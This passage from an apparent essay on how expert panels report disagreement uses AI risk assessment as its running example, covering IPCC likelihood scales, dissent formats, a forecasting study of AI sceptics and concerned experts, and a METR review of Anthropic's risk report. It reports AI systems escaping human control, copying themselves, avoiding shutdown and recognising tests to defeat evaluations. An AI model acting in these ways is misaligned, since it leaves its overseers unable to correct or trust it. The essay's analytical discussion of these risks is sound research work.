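*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither these ties nor the acknowledgment in the headline shows that anyone changed a finding, or in which direction. Someone with a stake in an AI company might want to play down its dangers, but Salvaggio argues that warnings of catastrophe also serve the industry, by advertising how powerful its products are.

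Before the article appeared, the United Nations had said that requiring members to disclose their interests helps keep the panel's advice impartial. But the public cannot see those disclosures. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommend publishing the disclosures and having a committee that can require members to stand aside.

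Conflicts matter more when a text needs everyone's agreement. If one of 40 experts raises or lowers their estimate by 20 percentage points, the average moves by only half a point, but an expert with a veto can delete a whole sentence.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended appointing only experts without direct ties to industry or government, with up to three industry-linked specialists in each working group. The UN was less strict, and Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, among the members. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of knowledge that outsiders lack, and DuPont's modellers made the 1985 ozone assessment more persuasive. But DuPont's results appeared next to those of other groups, so readers could compare them, which they cannot do with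 an objection made in a private meeting.

### What consensus is good for

A text that many different people have accepted is harder to dismiss. The UN Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, but they come from countries including the United States, China and Russia, so no government can easily call their joint findings a rival's propaganda. Ressa told reporters that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it did not prescribe policy. Negotiators can start from the agreed facts and argue about what to do, as they did with the 1985 ozone assessment.

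Negotiation also catches mistakes. The false claim about Himalayan glaciers was in a long chapter of the IPCC's 2007 volume, but not in the summary that governments approved line by line.

The agreed minimum is enough for many decisions, such as whether to take a precaution that is justified even on the mildest reading of the evidence. But a government needs to know how much worse things could be before it decides how high to build a sea wall or whether to prevent the release of a dangerous technology.

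### Signs that a tail is missing

A reader should first check the small print around a range for words such as "excluding" or "not assessed", then ask what the excluded process could add. A report that says only that a larger harm cannot be ruled out, and gives neither its size nor a rough probability, has not assessed the tail.

The stated probability of the range matters too. When the IPCC calls a range "likely", it means there is at least a 66% chance that the true value lies inside it. If the remaining probability is split evenly above and below the range, the chance of exceeding the top figure can be as high as one in six, which someone designing a flood barrier would consider a large risk.

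Comparing editions can also help. It is suspicious if the maximum estimate falls while scientists become less sure how the process works, as happened in 2007. There may be a good reason, such as better data on something else, but the report should state it. A reader should also check the cut-off date for evidence. A study that projected a rise of 50 to 140 centimetres from the past relationship between temperature and sea level appeared too late for the 2007 report.

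The authors' individual publications are also worth checking. If several authors have published much higher estimates than the joint report contains, the drafting probably removed those estimates. They may be wrong, but the report should explain why it omits them.

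## Reporting disagreement, and how readers take it

When the members of an assessment body cannot agree on a claim, they can publish their different views instead of cutting the claim. Several established formats exist for this.

### The IPCC's scales

IPCC authors label their findings with standard terms. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors to begin by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. If at least one of these is strong, authors try to combine them into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence expresses how far the authors trust a finding and is not a probability. Probabilities have a separate scale, called likelihood:

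| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The authors choose labels according to how much they know. If they understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, they rate only the evidence and agreement, and explain what drives the outcome and which indicators to watch. If they know the direction or rough size of an effect, they can add a level of confidence. They should generally use likelihood terms only when their confidence is high or very high. They must not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

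The labels let readers compare hundreds of findings, but they are too coarse for rare catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion. "Low agreement" could mean that the experts form two opposing camps or that their views are spread evenly.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, as the experts in an elicitation do. A panel that does this for a numerical question can publish the individual answers.

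### Plots, dissents and ranges

For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Granger Morgan and David Keith asked 16 American climate scientists how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and plotted each expert's range on a separate line. Most of the lines overlap at a few degrees. One is very short and lies close to zero, because that expert was confident there would be almost no warming. An average would have hidden this disagreement. The plot does not show the experts' reasons, though, and readers may mistake the 16 lines for a vote by the whole field.

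A signed dissent gives reasons. After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman added an appendix under his own name to the investigating commission's report. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, close to the engineers' figure. Feynman's appendix was useful because he disputed a specific number and explained why. Ireland's complaint about the tone of the 2024 interim report on AI gives readers much less to check. But a dissent does not show how many other members privately agree with it.

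Guidance issued in 1997 for American earthquake hazard studies told analysts to represent the views of the whole informed technical community. It came from a committee chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had also worked on the 1978 critique of the *Reactor Safety Study*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other sponsors had asked the committee to find out why two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, both from the 1980s, gave very different results for the same sites. The Commission later reworded the aim as capturing the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The center is the middle of the distribution, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range includes the tails.

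Under this rule, experts who favour a particular model present it to a team of evaluators, who question the experts and then weight the models. The evaluators have to set aside their own preferences. They give a small weight to a defensible minority model and none to a model that contradicts the data, so nobody can veto a view because they dislike it. A full study can take years. It also needs data that can rule models out. Seismologists have such data, but people assessing loss of control mostly lack it.

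### Plural and conditional advice

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argued in *Keep It Complex* (2010) that pressure for a single answer leads advisers to hide how much their conclusions depend on their assumptions. He gave the example of electricity generation, where published estimates of each technology's environmental cost varied so widely that someone could pick studies to support almost any ranking.

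Stirling wanted advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that it should present several reasonable interpretations and state the assumptions, values or circumstances on which each one depends. Ministers could still pick whichever interpretation suits them, as governments did with conflicting ozone reports, but because the assumptions are stated, they can be asked to defend their choice. The format is less suitable when the evidence clearly favours one interpretation, because it could make a settled question look open.

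To compare the formats, suppose that eight members of a panel give a harm a 1% chance and two give it 30%:

| Format | What the panel would publish | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC scales | "Limited evidence, low agreement" | A long report needs comparable labels for many findings |
| Expert-by-expert plot | Eight marks at 1% and two at 30% | All the experts can answer the same numerical question |
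| Signed dissent | A main text that gives 1%, and a statement by two members defending 30% | A few members reject a specific finding |
| Centre, body and range | One distribution, weighted by how well each model fits the evidence | A calculation needs a single input, and data can test the models |
| Plural and conditional advice | "1% if tests reveal dangerous faults, 30% if AI systems can hide them" | The views depend on assumptions that nobody can settle yet |

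### The 2025 wording on loss of control

In the executive summary of the 2025 Safety Report, Bengio writes that experts disagree widely about how likely AI systems are to escape human control in the next several years. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think the risk is modest but deserves attention because the harm could be severe.

A reader learns from the summary that the disagreement is wide and that at least some experts take the danger seriously. But the summary gives no numbers, and "modest" could mean 1% or 20%. It also leaves out how many experts hold each view, so the three uses of "some" may suggest three groups of similar size. The positions overlap too, since someone who considers loss of control implausible may still think it deserves attention because it would be so severe.

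The summary also omits the reasons, although the chapter on loss of control gives several. Bengio explains there that the danger depends on whether AI systems become able to undermine human control and whether they would use that ability. The evidence on whether they would use it is mixed. People find it harder to judge an AI system's work as its tasks become more complex, so they may reward the wrong behaviour during training. But training with human feedback has so far reduced some kinds of unwanted behaviour. Some mathematical models suggest that most goals would give a capable system a reason to evade control, but key ones wrongly assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training.

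The chapter also notes that if AI progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out that systems will become capable of escaping control within several years, but that this is unlikely if progress is slower. Including this in the summary would have improved it, because policymakers would have known to monitor the pace of progress.

### What opposing camps learned from each other

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives more detailed data on a related disagreement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the institute had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI discuss the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts suggested by the project's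 funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, mainly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both final medians count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, although the concerned group's is more than 160 times the sceptics'.

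Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor does the expected arrival of powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed mainly about four things:

- how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities in every relevant field
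- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups were much closer on the probability of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

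The two groups based these forecasts on different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. An assessment body should therefore not assume that more discussion, or a few years of new evidence, will produce agreement.

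The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so their answers do not show how common either view is. Their disagreement may also matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. Others would spend very different amounts in the two cases. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) argues that research into how AI models work is worthwhile at any probability, but that the amount to spend on it depends on the probability. Report writers should state which decisions a disagreement affects.

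### A fuller version

With these data, the passage on loss of control could look like this in Stirling's format:

Experts disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction or a near-permanent collapse by 2100. In 2023, the median estimate was 0.12% among 11 people chosen for their doubts and 20% among 11 chosen for their concern, though both groups expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100. The doubtful group assumed that AI would take centuries to become the main force shaping the future and that killing everyone would remain difficult. The concerned group assumed that AI would become dominant within decades and might well develop dangerous goals. Because people were chosen for their views, these groups do not show how common each view is. In a separate survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as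 bad as extinction. Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown should raise the lower estimates, and the higher ones should fall if evaluators have found no such abilities by 2030.

The survey figures come from the AI Impacts questionnaire, which Henry notes has been criticised for wording that tends towards alarm. The rewrite is still imperfect because it describes a catastrophe by 2100 instead of loss of control within several years, and loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic. An assessment body could fix this by putting its exact question to its own authors and publishing their answers. Bengio and colleagues partly addressed this in the 2026 edition by using the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts and the OECD's scenarios to be more specific.

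### Separating the best guess from the evidence

Reviewers can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as low. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

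Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It offers four lines of evidence, and says that two make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are independent, but they are less convincing if a model that recognises tests could defeat several of them at once. Anthropic lists underestimating this ability among its report's limitations.

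In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

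Reporting "low risk" together with limited confidence in that estimate is more useful than reporting "low risk" alone. Readers who know that the estimate depends on models' limited capabilities can see that it will stop holding as models improve. They can also see that better evidence is worth gathering, even though the current estimate is low. The IPCC's rules would discourage this combination because they generally reserve likelihood terms for findings with high confidence. For a harm with no observational record, following those rules would often mean giving no estimate at all.

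METR used the same approach in November for the danger that AI will automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. A reviewer's best guess is useful in the meantime, but readers should be able to check as much of the reasoning as possible.

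### Which minority views deserve space

An assessment body cannot report every dissenting opinion. Four questions help to separate a credible minority from a fringe one:

- **Does it describe a mechanism?** Its supporters should be able to explain, step by step, how the harm would happen or what would prevent it.
- **Does it deal with the evidence against it?** In the early 1990s some critics still said that CFCs were too heavy to reach the stratosphere, although scientists had been finding them there since 1975.
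- **Do its supporters have relevant expertise?** A famous scientist from another field may know less than an obscure specialist. Nobody has expertise in every step of an AI catastrophe, so it is better to ask this about the particular step in dispute.
- **Could it turn out to be wrong?** A forecast of extinction is no use as a test, but its supporters can say what they expect to see first.

A view can pass all four tests and still be mistaken. In 1986 some atmospheric scientists thought that rising air containing little ozone caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They had the right expertise and proposed a mechanism, and others could check their theory by looking for the upward flow it implied. Measurements of other gases then showed that the air was not rising in that way.

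A minority can also be right about the mechanism and wrong about the size of the harm. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at the University of Leeds, warned in 1990 that people might catch BSE from beef, and said Britain could virtually lose a generation in the worst case. He was right that people could catch it, but deaths were far below his worst case. A panel in 1990 should have reported his mechanism as a serious possibility and assessed his worst case separately.

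Giving a minority view too much space creates false balance, which makes a lopsided question look evenly divided. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles about global warming in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural changes alone could explain the warming. Derek Koehler showed in 2016 that telling readers how many experts hold each view does not fully prevent the problem. He gave people the number of economists on each side of several questions. When he added one comment from each side, people saw less difference between questions on which economists agreed and questions that divided them.

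A panel should state what share of experts holds each view, if it knows, and avoid pairing one supporter with one opponent. But a view held by few experts can still matter when the harm is extreme. If 5% of experts give a catastrophe a 20% chance and everyone else gives it zero, the average is still 1%. For AI catastrophe, the shares depend heavily on which experts the organisers ask, so neither giving the worried side equal space nor mentioning it only briefly is obviously fair.

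### Whether openness costs trust

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them run on the BBC News website. They tested whether people lose trust in experts who admit to uncertainty, as some officials fear. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A verbal statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more, but the effect was still small.

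Numbers also reduce misunderstanding. For a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from IPCC reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. People interpreted the likelihood terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they overestimated the probability of "very unlikely" events. Roughly a quarter of answers matched the IPCC's definitions when the sentences appeared in its usual format. Printing the numerical range beside the term raised the share to roughly 40%.

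Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how bad the outcome is. They add that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest that assessors consider reporting both.

Reporting disagreement between experts lowers readers' confidence more than reporting a numerical range does. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed dozens of experiments in 2020 and found that describing disagreement among scientists often had negative effects, while quantified error ranges had neutral or positive ones. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in 2014 that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. These findings partly support the objection to showing disagreement, but some loss of confidence in a finding is appropriate when experts really do disagree about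 it. The panel can limit any further loss by explaining why the experts disagree, so that readers do not attribute the disagreement to incompetence or bias.

How a panel describes the limits of its knowledge also affects how much readers trust it. In a 2019 experiment on sea-level rise, Lauren Howe and colleagues found that giving Americans both a best and a worst case increased their trust in scientists, but giving only a worst case did not. The gain disappeared when the researchers also told participants that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. Panels on AI and engineered pathogens often have to make a similar admission, and should expect to lose some trust when they do.

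More recent work suggests that openness is most valuable with sceptical readers. In a 2022 study, John Kerr and colleagues compared persuasive messages about COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that disclosed risks and uncertainties. People with neutral or negative views of the subject consistently found the balanced messages more trustworthy. However, the persuasive message about nuclear power increased support for nuclear power more than the balanced one did, despite being trusted less. An official who wants support for a policy may therefore prefer a different text from an assessment body that wants readers to trust its evidence.

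Hiding uncertainty can also reduce trust later. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) gave people either a confident or an uncertain announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, then told them that the vaccine was less effective than expected. Trust fell more among those who had read the confident announcement. Similarly, the Phillips inquiry into BSE in Britain found that the public felt betrayed when the government announced the probable link to human disease in 1996, and lost confidence in government statements about risk.
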